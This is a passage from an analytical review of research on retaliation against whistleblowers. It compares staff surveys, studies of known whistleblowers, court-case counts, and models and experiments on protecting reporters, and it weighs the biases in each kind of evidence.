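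An employee who hasn't yet reported can't make much use of this, because she doesn't know which row she will end up in. She also can't easily predict how managers will react. A second survey, covering 15 of the agencies, asked whistleblowers how much support they had expected. Their expectations of colleagues were fairly accurate (a correlation of −0.38 with bad treatment), but their expectations of managers were unrelated to what managers did (0.04).

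Two results suggest that status protects whistleblowers. In the lower-risk group, managers treated 12% of part-time, casual and contract staff badly, compared with 4% of full-time staff. In the higher-risk group, whistleblowers whom colleagues left alone were on average six years older than those whom colleagues mistreated. By contrast, Parmerlee and colleagues had earlier found that organizations retaliated more against whistleblowers they valued.

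### What came first in the external cases

External reporting has the largest odds ratio in the Australian study, but the survey has the same timing problem as the American ones. Most people who reported externally had already reported internally, so Brown and Olsen presume that in most cases the reprisals or conflict had already begun, and that the external report then made some of them worse.

In her doctoral thesis for the same project, *In the public interest or out of desperation?*, Annakin (2011) examined whether reprisals came before or after external reporting. She drew on interviews with 50 whistleblowers, 28 of whom described reprisals or other bad treatment. None of the interviewees believed they had suffered specifically for reporting externally. She concludes that the reprisals were a reason for reporting externally, not a result of it.

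Her evidence is better than a correlation because people could describe the order of events, but it still depends on their guesses about motive. An employee whose manager has already moved her desk and taken away her work can't easily tell whether the next reprisal is for her first report or her second. The outside agencies also tended to send complaints back to the department concerned, which then had to answer them. Some whistleblowers felt this exposed them to risks they had not foreseen.

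Nearly all external reports in this study went to another part of the government, such as an ombudsman, an auditor-general or an anti-corruption commission. Fewer than 1% of employees had gone to the media. The results therefore don't show how an Australian department would treat someone who gave its secrets to a journalist, let alone to a foreign body.

The agencies also did little to protect whistleblowers. Annakin found no really successful intervention against reprisals in the interviewees' cases. Only 26% of the agencies' own case-handlers had any confidence that the law could protect whistleblowers. Most reprisals were informal and left no documents to investigate. One manager described a department that regraded a whistleblower's post and gave it to someone else. The whistleblower appealed and won the job back, but within days the department told her it was restructuring the unit and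 would probably remove her position. The manager saw no way to prove that the restructuring was aimed at the whistleblower.

### The managers' version

Reporters in all these surveys described their own treatment, so the results might reflect grievance as much as retaliation. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) describes a larger follow-up that tested this by also asking people other than the reporters. It surveyed 17,778 people in 46 Australian and New Zealand organizations, ten of them businesses or non-profits. The survey included 5,055 people who had reported wrongdoing. Another 3,604 people, who were managers or worked in fields such as audit, compliance and human resources, each described a case in which someone else had made a report.

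Among the reporters, 42% said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly. The managers and specialists reported such treatment in 34% of their cases. The two groups described different cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much reporters exaggerate. But managers have little reason to invent mistreatment by other managers, and they still described it in a third of the cases.

In both groups' accounts, managers also treated reporters worse when the wrongdoer was more senior. The average rating of managers' treatment was slightly better than neutral when the wrongdoers were ordinary employees, fell with each step up in seniority, and was close to "quite badly" when they were senior managers. In a regression, the wrongdoer's seniority was the strongest predictor of bad treatment by managers in both sets of accounts, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.25 (zero would mean no relationship).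 It again made no significant difference to how colleagues treated the reporter.

The 2019 analysis avoids part of the timing problem because Brown and his team mostly used factors that an organization can identify when it first receives a report. Retaliation may drive a whistleblower to a regulator, but it can't change how senior they were when they first reported. The team left out external reporting and the result of the investigation, which were the two strongest factors in 2008.

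Confidentiality had made no difference in 2008 but was now the second strongest predictor. This may be because the model included a different set of factors. It may also be because news of a report spreads once managers and the reporter are in open conflict, so that some of the lost confidentiality results from the mistreatment.

Support for the claim about systemic wrongdoing is weaker here. In the reporters' accounts, the number of people involved in the wrongdoing was weakly linked to bad treatment by managers (0.07), and in the managers' accounts the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. The link to bad treatment by colleagues was somewhat stronger in both sets of accounts. All the factors together explained less than a quarter of the variation in how managers treated reporters, so most of it depended on things the survey didn't measure.

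The case of Sally McDow, head of compliance at a large Australian energy company, shows how an internal report can fail when managers approve of the wrongdoing. By her account, other managers asked her to falsify audit findings about the risk of breaking environmental and other laws, and the company had already dismissed senior colleagues over similar requests. She reported this to her superiors, and the company gave the first review to someone with a background in human resources, who dismissed her concerns. When the board later asked for an investigation, several people implicated in the cover-up received important roles in it. Outside experts eventually confirmed most of her allegations, but she had lost her job, and in 2017 the company settled her claim for reprisal.

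According to the 2019 report, Norwegian research published in 2011 by Brita Bjørkelo and others also found that managers mistreat whistleblowers more than colleagues do. Norway's legal system and tradition of labor relations differ from Australia's, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to Australian workplaces.

### American companies

The main surveys of company employees come from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a non-profit group in Virginia formerly called the Ethics Research Center. The Center's *Increasing Employee Reporting Free From Retaliation* (2015) analyzes its 2013 survey of American private-sector workers, in which 21% of those who reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation.

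The retaliation rate rose with the wrongdoer's rank, from 18% when the main offender was not a manager to 30% for a supervisor, 35% for a middle manager and 37% for top management. It also rose from 20% for a single incident to 32% for ongoing misconduct, and from 22% when one person was involved to 33% when the misconduct was company-wide. These percentages aren't adjusted for other factors, so they can't show whether widespread misconduct is dangerous to report in itself or only because it tends to involve senior people. The 2019 Australian data suggest that these features do occur together. Reports that mixed a public wrong with a personal grievance were more likely than purely public ones to involve several wrongdoers (77% against 45%) and to implicate a manager (82% against 51%).

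The Ethics Research Center found much larger differences between types of company. It scored each company's ethics program on six features, such as whether the company rewarded ethical conduct and whether employees were willing to seek advice. Retaliation affected 4% of reporters at companies with all six features and 53% at companies with none. Similarly, about 5% of reporters suffered retaliation where employees thought top managers would do the right thing, compared with 46% where they didn't.

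These figures may overstate how far leaders determine what happens to whistleblowers, because the same employee described both the company and the retaliation. One of the six features is "freedom to question management without fear", and someone whose manager has just punished her for a report is unlikely to say that her company has it.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing, half of them trust their leaders, and 20% of each half suffer retaliation. Trust then has no connection with the risk of retaliation. But if 90 of the 100 trusting people who suffered retaliation stop trusting their leaders, a later survey would find 410 people who trust their leaders, of whom 10 (2%) suffered retaliation, and 590 who don't, of whom 190 (32%) did. Good leaders would appear to reduce the risk by more than 90%, even though they made no difference.

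Good programs probably reduce retaliation somewhat, but the 4% and 53% figures don't measure by how much. The figures for the wrongdoer's rank are less prone to this distortion, because being punished doesn't change a reporter's view of whether the offender was a supervisor or a vice-president.

Among people who reported externally, 40% gave past retaliation as a reason and 36% said they were unhappy with the response to an internal report. The share of whistleblowers who went to the government rose with the offender's rank, from 8% for non-managers to 17% for senior leaders. This could also make external reporting appear dangerous even if it is not, because people who report externally have more often accused someone powerful.

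Among people who reported wrongdoing in these companies, senior leaders and non-managers suffered retaliation at the same rate, 22%. Of those who suffered it, 52% of the senior leaders said that someone had harassed them at home, compared with 9% of the non-managers, and 36% reported physical harm to themselves or their property, compared with 7%. The figures for senior leaders probably come from few people, but they are more consistent with the idea that well-placed whistleblowers pose a bigger threat to the company than with the idea that they are too valuable to lose.

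### Why the rates run from 8% to 79%

Later editions of the American survey found much higher rates. The *Global Workplace Survey*, which the same group released through PR Newswire in 2018, gave 44% for the United States, double the 2013 figure. The group put the American rate at 79% for 2020. Jaeger, writing for the legal site JD Supra, gives a worldwide rate of 46% in both the 2020 and 2023 reports. The newest American edition (Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2025) found that employees were less likely than in 2020 to believe they had experienced retaliation.

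At the other extreme, only about 8% of whistleblowers in a survey of internal auditors reported retaliation. Finding problems is an auditor's job, and managers expect their reports. In the same survey, auditors who had reported anonymously fared worse than others once their identity came out. Managers may take anonymity as a sign of distrust, or the auditors who chose it may already have had reason to be afraid.

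| Survey | Who counted as a reporter | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Auditors who reported wrongdoing | about 8% |
| US companies, 2013 | Employees who reported misconduct | 21% |
| Australian public servants, 2006–07 | Those who reported a public wrong outside their job duties | 22% |
| US federal employees, 2010 | Only those whose identity became known | 36% |
| Australia and New Zealand, 2017–18 | Anyone who reported, including personal grievances | 42% |
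| Australian volunteers, same project as 2006–07 | People who chose to describe their experience of reporting | 66% |
| US companies, 2020 | Employees who reported misconduct | 79% |

Much of the variation between the surveys' results comes from who answered. The clearest example is the second Australian survey, which relied on volunteers from 15 agencies who had reported wrongdoing between 2002 and 2004. Two thirds of them described deliberate bad treatment. The general survey also covered those agencies and found that about 22% were treated badly, almost the same as its national result. The rate among volunteers was three times as high, mainly, it seems, because people with bad experiences were more willing to take part.

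Measured retaliation rates also depend on who counts as a reporter. The American federal rate of 36% corresponds to an estimated 15% of all reporters, which is lower than Australia's 22%, although the published figures make the American government look like the more dangerous employer. The rise in Australia from 22% to 42% is also hard to interpret, because only the later figure includes people who complained solely about matters such as bullying.

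Wording can have an equally large effect. In 2024 EY, the accounting firm, asked people in 53 countries whether they had suffered retaliation or had witnessed adverse consequences for someone else who reported. Four in ten board members said yes, compared with 17% of employees. If a company fires one whistleblower in front of 20 colleagues, all 21 people can answer yes to this question. Surveys also list reprisals differently. The American company survey had a single box for harm to a person or property, which 16% of those who suffered retaliation ticked. The Australian volunteers had separate boxes, and among those who suffered reprisals, about 17% ticked damage to or theft of property, but only 2% ticked assault.

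The period each survey covers also varies, from 12 months in the federal surveys to two years in the first Australian one. Managers have more time to retaliate over a longer period, but whistleblowers also have longer to forget slights.

None of this fully explains how the American company rate went from 21% to 79% in seven years. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative updated its American and global measures in 2017, according to its *2021 ECI GBES State of Ethics Compliance in Workplace* (2021), and this might account for some of the first jump. The second jump came after the update. It's hard to believe that retaliation actually became almost four times as common, and a series that moves this much is a poor guide to the risk in any one year.

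Comparisons between countries are no more reliable. In the 2018 release, India had the highest rate of retaliation, at 74%, and China the lowest, at 29%. The gap may mean that Chinese employers are more tolerant, that Chinese employees report only when they are sure they are right, or that they are wary of criticizing an employer in a questionnaire.

### Comparisons that survive

Comparisons within a single survey are more reliable, because everyone answered the same questions over the same period. A loose definition of retaliation that inflates the rate for people who accused a director should also inflate the rate for people who accused a clerk.

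On this basis, the wrongdoer's rank is the best-supported predictor of retaliation. The American company figures of 18% and 37% correspond to an odds ratio of about 2.7, the same as Brown and Olsen's estimate for Australian public servants. The match is partly coincidence, since one figure compares top managers with non-managers and the other compares superiors with everyone else. Still, the effect appears in two countries, in companies and in government, and in managers' accounts as well as whistleblowers'. Rehg and colleagues' study found no direct effect, which is consistent with this if powerful wrongdoers bring about much of the retaliation by reducing support for the whistleblower.

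The evidence on systemic wrongdoing is similar but less consistent. Frequent or widespread misconduct was associated with more retaliation in the American companies and in the first Australian survey, but the follow-up found only a weak link between such misconduct and how managers behaved. None of these surveys asked directly whether leaders had ordered or approved the wrongdoing. The claim about sanctioned wrongdoing therefore relies on employees' opinions of their leaders, which retaliation can change.

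In the surveys, people who reported outside their organization were much more likely to have suffered retaliation. This association is one of the strongest but also the hardest to interpret, because Annakin's interviews and the reasons company employees gave for going outside suggest that much of the retaliation came before the external report.

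## Studies of known whistleblowers and of court cases

Staff surveys reach few people who reported externally and hardly anyone whose employer has dismissed them. Some researchers have therefore studied known whistleblowers, whom they found through a telephone support line, newspaper archives or court decisions. These studies cover severe reprisals that a staff survey would miss, but they can't show how common those reprisals are.

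### Callers to a support line

Rothschild and Miethe's 1999 study grew out of a magazine article. In the early 1990s, *Parade* ran a short piece about whistleblowers that included the toll-free number of a support service run by a man in Maryland. He received nearly 1,000 calls and shared the callers' numbers with Rothschild, a sociologist, as she told Joshi (2005) in *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*. Everyone agreed to talk once they believed that the researchers really came from a university. The study covered 394 whistleblowers and 218 silent observers, who had seen wrongdoing but hadn't reported it.

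Of the internal reporters, 69% had been fired or forced to resign or retire, compared with about 84% of the external reporters. (In Rothschild's account, the 69% applies only to internal reporters, although Edirisinghe and colleagues give it as the rate for whistleblowers in general.) The 1999 paper put the rate of retaliation 10 to 15 percentage points higher for external reporters than for internal ones.

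Most of the whistleblowers also described harm beyond their careers: 84% had severe depression or anxiety, 66% had suffered a severe financial decline, and 53% said the affair had harmed their family relations. Rothschild remembered Anne, who handled unmarked drums in a chemicals factory and wanted to know what was in them. She developed tumors in her mouth and brain, her employer fired her, and some of her former co-workers scorned her.

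People in this much trouble have more reason to call a support line than people whose managers thanked them. An invented example shows how much this could matter. In it, 20% of 1,000 internal reporters and 35% of 1,000 external reporters lose their jobs. Of all those who lost their jobs, 20% call the line, compared with only 2% of those who kept theirs.

| | Callers who lost their jobs | Other callers | Rate of job loss among callers |
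|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reporters (true rate 20%) | 40 | 16 | 71% |
| External reporters (true rate 35%) | 70 | 13 | 84% |

The rates among callers are close to the ones Rothschild gave, although the true rates are far lower. So her 69% needn't mean that most American whistleblowers lost their jobs. The comparison between the two groups is more trustworthy. In the example, external reporters really are in more danger, and the callers' answers correctly suggest it. (The odds ratio is about 2.2 both in the whole population and among the callers.)

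Even the comparison is valid only if internal and external reporters in the same situation are equally likely to call. Suppose the true rate of job loss is 20% for both groups, but external reporters who kept their jobs call only half as often as internal reporters who kept theirs, perhaps because a regulator is already advising them. Then 40 external callers will have lost their jobs and 8 will not, a rate of 83%, and external reporting will look more dangerous than internal reporting even though the risk is the same. As in the staff surveys, some people may also have reported externally only after the retaliation.

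Rothschild and Miethe also found that retaliation was most certain and most severe against people who had exposed large, routine wrongdoing on which the organization's profits depended. Near and Miceli's theory predicts this pattern, and the finding supports the claim about systemic wrongdoing more clearly than the staff surveys do.

However, retaliation can change how systemic the wrongdoing looks to the whistleblower. An accountant who reports a false invoice may at first think one man is responsible. If the finance director then fires her, she may conclude that the whole department was involved, and she may be right. Another accountant reports an identical invoice, her director thanks her, and she never learns that six other people were doing the same thing. A researcher who interviews both women will record systemic wrongdoing followed by retaliation in the first case, and an isolated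 act without retaliation in the second. To avoid this, the researcher would need evidence of the wrongdoing from a source other than the whistleblower, such as an auditor's findings.

### Thirty-three dismissed employees

In a 1998 paper, two researchers compared 33 whistleblowers whose employers had wrongfully fired them, some of whom had reported internally and others externally. Management had retaliated more extensively against the external reporters, and in a different pattern. The external reporters had also worked for the organization for less time, had stronger evidence of the wrongdoing, and tended to be more successful in changing the organization's conduct. The researchers concluded that internal and external whistleblowing need separate theories.

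All 33 had lost their jobs, so the comparison can't show whether external reporting makes dismissal more likely. It covers only the severity of retaliation, meaning what else employers did to the people they fired. The sample is also small. If the two groups were about the same size, each person would count for about six percentage points, so three unusual cases could produce a gap of 18 points.

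The other differences between the groups make it hard to attribute the harsher treatment to the external report. Strong evidence threatens managers wherever the employee takes it, and a newer employee has had less time to make friends who will defend her. An employer might have treated these people just as badly if they had taken the same evidence to the head of compliance. A researcher with several hundred cases could compare internal and external reporters who had similar evidence and length of service, but 33 cases would leave too few people in each group.

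The finding about success is surprising because, in the first Australian survey, managers were less likely to mistreat people whose reports had led to an improvement. The difference may depend on who made the improvement. If a department fixes a problem after an internal report, its managers have presumably accepted that the whistleblower was right. But managers forced to change by a regulator or a newspaper may still think she was wrong, and may also resent the defeat.

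### A survey of 72 South Koreans

On the limits of outside support, Edirisinghe and colleagues cite a survey of external whistleblowers in South Korea. The survey's researchers wanted to know how employers and colleagues treated such whistleblowers who stayed in their jobs. They searched the databases of major daily newspapers from 1992 to 2013 for people who had disclosed wrongdoing to the media or to outside authorities. They then traced these people through former colleagues, friends, campaign groups and social networks, and arrived at 143 names.

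The researchers asked each person whether they had quit shortly before or after reporting, and excluded those who had. This left 72 people, 65 of them men. All 72 took part, though persuading them took just over three years and some visits in person.

The questionnaire listed 13 kinds of bullying by superiors and 11 by colleagues. Respondents rated how often each had happened, from 1 (never) to 5 (almost every day), in the six months since they became known as the source. If they took this to mean the first six months, a man whose case made the news in 1995 would have had to recall events from about 20 years earlier.

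The most common form of bullying by superiors was excessive monitoring of the whistleblower's work, which averaged 3.90 on a scale where 4 meant one to three times a week. The most common form by colleagues was ignoring or excluding the whistleblower, at 4.19. Superiors mainly bullied whistleblowers through their work, for example by withholding information they needed, while colleagues gossiped and made insulting remarks. Threats or physical violence were the least common form of bullying by colleagues, but they averaged 2.14, where 2 meant one to three times in six months.

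The survey included no internal reporters, so these people were compared with ordinary employees. In earlier surveys, roughly 10% to 25% of ordinary employees had experienced at least one such act in six months, while the vast majority of the 72 had. This shows that external whistleblowers named in newspapers are treated much worse than the average employee, but not that they are treated worse than internal whistleblowers.

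### How bullying spreads, and whether outsiders can stop it

In a regression, bullying by superiors was by far the strongest predictor of bullying by colleagues, with a coefficient of 0.862 for how often colleagues bullied the whistleblower and 0.938 for how much it distressed him. Colleagues' understanding of why the person had reported was linked to slightly less frequent bullying (−0.118), but not to less distress. Support from government agencies or non-governmental organizations (NGOs) did not significantly predict either.

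The researchers suggest that superiors set an example, encourage the staff to join in, or make it obvious that nobody will stop them. If so, how a whole workplace treats a whistleblower depends heavily on a few managers. This would help explain why hostility from managers predicted retaliation so consistently in the American federal surveys.

But the coefficient of 0.862 probably exaggerates the effect, because the same person rated both the superiors and the colleagues. Two items, withholding information and threats or violence, also appeared on both lists. And colleagues may sometimes have started the bullying before managers joined in.

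In Australia, bad treatment by managers usually didn't spread to colleagues in this way. In the first Australian survey, more than two thirds of the whistleblowers whom managers mistreated had no complaint about colleagues. Unlike most of the Australians, the Korean whistleblowers had appeared in the newspapers. Publicity gives colleagues their own reasons to be angry, such as embarrassment or fear for the organization's future.

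The finding on outside support is weaker than it appears. Respondents rated the support they had received from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The average rating was 4.1 for families, 3.3 for colleagues' understanding, 2.7 for NGOs and 1.9 for the government. Most respondents seem to have had little help from the government, so their answers can't show what a lot of help would have achieved. The sample was also barely large enough. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 71 people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect they anticipated, and they could easily have missed a weaker one.

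Outside support could also influence colleagues through the managers, much as the wrongdoer's power may have worked through loss of support at the US base. If a regulator persuaded a company's managers to stop bullying the whistleblower and her colleagues then stopped too, the regression would show no effect of the regulator. The researchers had predicted that outside support wouldn't affect colleagues. Whether it restrains the employer is a separate question, which matters more to someone worried about dismissal.

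The threat of punishment sometimes fails to prevent retaliation. C. Fred Alford's book *Whistleblowers* (2001) includes an American federal employee who gave evidence to a Senate committee. The committee had said explicitly that she should suffer no retaliation, and her bosses knew they would lose their own jobs if they fired her. They fired her anyway, because they were so angry at what they saw as a betrayal. On the theory that leaders weigh advantages and disadvantages, this shouldn't happen, though one such case doesn't show how often threats of punishment fail.

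### Why most court cases follow internal reports

Some whistleblowers' lawyers have used court records to draw the opposite conclusion about external reporting. In *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, Kohn, Petit and colleagues counted reported court decisions from 2010 to 2018 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Dodd-Frank Act, two American laws that protect people who report securities fraud and related offenses. In 102 cases the record made clear how the employee had reported. The retaliation followed a purely internal report in 91% of them, a purely external report to the government in 5%, and reports of both kinds in 4%.

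They also looked separately at the 19 cases the employee had won on the merits. Eighteen involved only internal reports and one involved both kinds. They conclude that internal reporters face "higher rates of retaliation" than people who go to the government.

Stephen Kohn is a founding partner of Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that specializes in whistleblowing. The firm's *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* (2024) describes his co-authors as members of its legal staff. They use the count to argue that Dodd-Frank should protect internal reporters, and to defend rules that let people claim a government reward without reporting internally first. A firm that represents whistleblowers has an interest in both arguments. But the decisions are public, so anyone who doubts the count can repeat it. The problem is the conclusion they draw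 from it.

A rate of retaliation is the number of people who suffered it divided by the number who reported. Court records supply something like the first number but not the second. Since far more people report internally than externally, most retaliation cases will involve internal reporters even if external reporting is more dangerous. Here is a hypothetical workforce with 1,000 whistleblowers, using the same invented risks as before:

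| | Whistleblowers | Risk of retaliation | Number who suffer it | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reporters | 950 | 20% | 190 | about 92% |
| External reporters | 50 | 35% | 17 or 18 | about 8% |

A lawyer who saw only the cases from this workforce would find that about 92% followed internal reports, almost exactly the share Kohn and colleagues found. Yet an external reporter in it is nearly twice as likely to suffer retaliation as an internal one. A single set of risks could therefore produce both the court count and the results of Rothschild and Miethe's study.

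Kohn and colleagues may still be right. About nine of their 102 cases, or 9%, involved a report to the government, with or without an internal report as well. If 9% of all whistleblowers in these companies went to the government, they would be as likely as the other whistleblowers to end up in such a case. If only 3% did, they would be about three times as likely, and if 20% did, less than half as likely.

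Surveys don't show which of these figures is closest to the truth. In the Ethics Research Center's survey of company employees, the share of whistleblowers who went to the government ranged from 8% to 17%, depending on the offender's rank. If the share were the same for securities fraud, reporting to the government would look about as safe as reporting internally, or safer. But the survey covers all kinds of misconduct, and the share for securities fraud may be quite different.

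### Reports that the employer doesn't know about

Some external reporters are probably safer, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. Dodd-Frank lets people report anonymously and confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Kohn and colleagues themselves suggest that anonymity has reduced retaliation against external reporters.

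Secret reports also affect how researchers classify cases. In *Digital Realty v. Somers*, a 2018 case about who can sue under Dodd-Frank, the Supreme Court discussed an employee who has reported to both her company and the SEC (the passage appears in Zuckerman Law's *Protections for SEC Whistleblowers Post Digital Realty*, 2019). If the company doesn't know about the SEC report, it can be retaliating only for the internal one. A researcher who sorts cases by the report that provoked the retaliation would count her as an internal reporter, even though she had also gone to the SEC. The Court noted that even when an employer knows about both reports, it can be hard to prove which one motivated the retaliation.

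According to the National Law Review, about 85% of SEC award recipients had first raised their concerns internally. These are successful whistleblowers, so the figure may not hold for everyone who contacts the SEC. Still, it suggests that most people who report to a regulator have already made an internal report that their employers could retaliate against.

An average risk for external reporters can therefore combine two very different levels of risk. The invented figure of 35% would result if half of the external reporters stayed hidden from their employers and faced a 10% risk of retaliation, while the other half were found out and faced a 60% risk. If the risk for internal reporters were 20%, external reporting would be safer for someone who could stay hidden but much more dangerous for someone who couldn't. Everyone in the Korean survey had been found out. Whether the employer can identify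 the reporter might matter more than whether the report stays inside the organization, but the court count can't be used to test this because people who stayed hidden and kept their jobs had nothing to sue about.

### Which cases reach a published judgment

A whistleblower's case appears in a count of court decisions only if she recognizes the retaliation, finds a law that covers her, files a claim in time, and neither settles nor gives up. For *Why Whistleblowers Lose*, Modesitt (2013) searched a commercial database for state-court decisions from the first quarter of 2012 that dealt with the substance of a whistleblower's claim, and found 34.

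Of these decisions, 28 came from appeal courts, since the database probably includes only a small share of trial courts' rulings. Employees had won on the merits at the first stage in three of the 34 cases, or 9%. That probably understates their success, because cases settled on good terms don't appear in the record. An employer with a lot to hide has a strong reason to offer them, so the missing cases may include some of the most serious wrongdoing.

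Whistleblowers' success rate varies greatly with the stage of the case. Modesitt cites research by Richard Moberly on Sarbanes-Oxley claims, which employees have to take first to OSHA. Over the law's first decade, OSHA's investigators found for the employee in only 1.8% of cases. A study of California jury verdicts found that whistleblowers won 63% of the time. At least part of this difference is probably due to which cases reach a jury, since by then the weak claims have mostly failed and many of the strong ones have settled.

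Whistleblowers in Modesitt's cases most often lost because they couldn't prove that the report had caused the punishment. Causation was at issue in 15 of the 34 cases, and the trial court decided it against the employee in 13 of them, always without a full trial. In one case, a man lost his job soon after raising concerns about billing at a medical clinic. The Michigan Court of Appeals held that the timing alone was not enough to connect the two.

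In another case, a Chrysler employee had reported a wastewater overflow. He argued that the company had a motive to fire him because it had a new policy against telling the government about such overflows. The company won after producing evidence that he had misbehaved at work. Modesitt thinks that in six of the 13 cases the trial judges appear to have decided questions of fact that they should have left to a jury.

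These obstacles make court records a poor guide to who suffers retaliation. A manager who fires someone the day after her report, and says why in an email, is more likely to appear in the records as a proven retaliator than one who waits eight months and collects examples of lateness. Mild reprisals such as shunning are seldom worth the cost of a lawsuit, and records of employment claims omit people whose main punishment was a criminal charge.

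People who reported externally in secret have particular trouble proving causation, because they must show that the employer knew about the report or at least suspected it. None of the 19 successful cases involved a purely external reporter. This might be because such reporters are safe from retaliation, because they find it hard to prove, or because of chance. If 5% of all successful cases were purely external, a group of 19 would contain none of them more than a third of the time.

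A change in the law can alter the mix of cases. Before *Digital Realty*, the SEC and most federal courts believed that Dodd-Frank protected people who had reported only internally. The Supreme Court ruled that this protection applies only to people who have reported to the SEC. Internal reporters can still sue under Sarbanes-Oxley, but they would presumably make up a smaller share of Dodd-Frank cases in a new count than in the old one, even if companies treated their employees as before.

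### People who had already left

Of the 72 Korean whistleblowers who had stayed on after reporting, 38 later left because of the aftermath. A survey of current staff could have reached only the other 34, who may well have had an easier time.

The researchers had also excluded the 71 people who quit shortly before or after reporting. Adding these to the 38 gives 109 of the original 143, or 76%, who had left. Some of the 71 may have resigned first and reported afterwards, when their employers could do less to them, so the 76% isn't a rate of retaliation. But it is close to Rothschild's 84% for external reporters, even though the two groups came from different countries and the researchers found them in different ways.

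Known whistleblowers also fared badly in a study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales of alleged frauds at American companies between 1996 and 2004. According to Modesitt, 82% of the employees who had exposed these frauds said their company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties. Many said they wouldn't do it again, and some had to move to another town or industry to escape harassment. Journalists who exposed frauds were more likely to find better jobs afterwards. They did not work for the companies they wrote about, so those companies had much less power to punish them.

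Modesitt contrasts the 82% with the 22% in the 2011 survey of American workers. That survey missed people who were out of work because of their reports, but this can't account for most of the gap, since Smith and Brown's upper limit for Australia, which allowed for such people, was only about 30%. Most of the difference must come from the kinds of cases studied. Frauds large enough for researchers to identify years later are more serious than most wrongdoing at work, and they more often involve senior people. For someone about to expose a fraud of that size, 82% may be closer to the real risk than 22%, because the survey also included people who reported minor wrongdoing, such as a colleague padding his expenses.

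## Formal models and experiments on who gets punished

The people in surveys and court records chose whether to report, whom to accuse and where to complain. An employee who accuses a director to a regulator therefore differs in many ways from one who accuses a clerk to a supervisor, and researchers can't assign real employees to either role. But economists can change one condition at a time in a model, and experimenters can do the same with volunteers.

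### A threat that costs nothing

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model a game between an authority, a possible wrongdoer and an employee who knows what he has done. The authority can intervene, for example by sending inspectors, but it can't verify what the employee says. The wrongdoer can't see her message, only whether the inspectors arrive.

The authority first chooses a rule for when to inspect. The wrongdoer, who knows the rule, threatens to punish the employee in a specific way if there is an inspection. She then decides whether to report, and the authority follows its rule. If there is an inspection, he carries out his threat.

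Suppose an authority inspects every time an insider reports wrongdoing and never otherwise. An inspection then proves that she reported, so the wrongdoer can threaten to ruin her if inspectors come. If the threat frightens her into silence, no inspectors come and he never has to carry it out. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that an authority that responds too readily to reports stops insiders from reporting.

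Now suppose the authority also inspects 20% of the time when it has received no report. Suppose too that the punishment would be as bad for the employee as losing $100,000, and that speaking up is worth $85,000 to her because silence would weigh on her conscience. (These figures are invented.) Under the first rule, reporting would leave her $15,000 worse off than staying silent, so she stays silent. Under the second, silence carries a one-in-five chance of the same punishment, an expected loss of $20,000, which is more than the $15,000 she would lose by reporting, so she does better to report.

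The wrongdoer could silence her again with a harsher threat, but the threatened punishment would have to be as bad for her as losing more than about $106,000. One time in five, he would also have to punish someone who had kept quiet or reveal that he was bluffing.

### What an inspection gives away

Random inspections also make it harder to work out who reported. Suppose ten of 100 sites have a reporter, and an authority inspects all ten. The wrongdoer at an inspected site wants to know how likely it is that somebody there reported.

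| Share of the other 90 sites that the authority inspects | Total inspections | Chance that an inspected site has a reporter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 100% |
| 5% | 14 or 15 | about 69% |
| 20% | 28 | about 36% |
| 50% | 55 | about 18% |
| 100% | 100 | 10% |

At 20%, the authority inspects the ten sites with a report and 18 of the others, so the chance is 10 in 28. The first few random inspections provide the most cover. Going from none to 5% adds only four or five inspections and lowers the chance by 31 percentage points, while going from 50% to 100% adds 45 and lowers it by eight.

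The drawback is that 18 of the inspections are not prompted by a report. Some of them may uncover wrongdoing that nobody dared to report, but most will probably find less than an inspection based on a tip. An authority that can't carry out 28 inspections could ignore some of its reports instead. If it inspected half of the sites with a report and 10% of the others, it would make 14 inspections, and the chance that a given inspection was prompted by a report would still be 5 in 14, or 36%. The wrongdoer's suspicion depends on how much more likely an inspection is at a site with a report than at one without, and under both policies it is five times as likely. However, under the second policy, half of the reporters would get no response.

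The scheme also becomes less effective as it encourages more people to report. If employees feel safer and the number of sites with a reporter rises from ten to 30, while the authority still inspects 20% of the other sites at random, the chance that an inspected site has a reporter is 30 in 44, or 68%. To bring that back to 36%, the authority would have to inspect 77% of the sites without a report.

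This assumes that the wrongdoer knows some inspections are random and can't tell which. If inspectors who have a tip go straight to the right filing cabinet, inspecting other sites does little to hide the reporter. The example also assumes only one possible reporter at each site. If four people could have made the report, the average suspicion of each is only 9%, although a ruthless wrongdoer could punish all four.

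How much protection 36% provides depends on how sure the wrongdoer needs to be before punishing someone. A manager who might have to defend a dismissal in court may hesitate if his suspicion is probably wrong, but someone who answers to no court may act on a suspicion with only a 10% chance of being right.

To be deterred, the employee must also believe the threat, but the wrongdoer gains little by carrying it out once the inspectors have come. The threat can still be believable if the wrongdoer might retaliate out of anger, as the bosses in Alford's book did when they fired a Senate witness.

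### A test in two garment factories

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea at two factories of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed 2,245 workers by phone and asked whether their direct supervisors had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually.

The researchers randomly assigned some workers to a group for which the survey automatically recorded two in every ten answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. They call this hard garbling. An automatic complaint works like a random inspection, because anyone who saw a complaint on file couldn't be sure the worker had made it.

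When interviewers asked workers directly and recorded their answers unchanged, 9.9% reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. Hard garbling increased reports of threats by 45%, of physical harassment by 290% and of sexual harassment by 271%.

These figures exclude the automatic complaints. The researchers can't tell which complaints are real, but they know how many they added, so they can estimate the share of workers who meant to complain. If 26% of the recorded answers are complaints, they subtract the 20% that would be there if nobody had complained. They then divide the remaining 6% by 80%, the share of answers not automatically recorded as complaints, which gives 7.5%.

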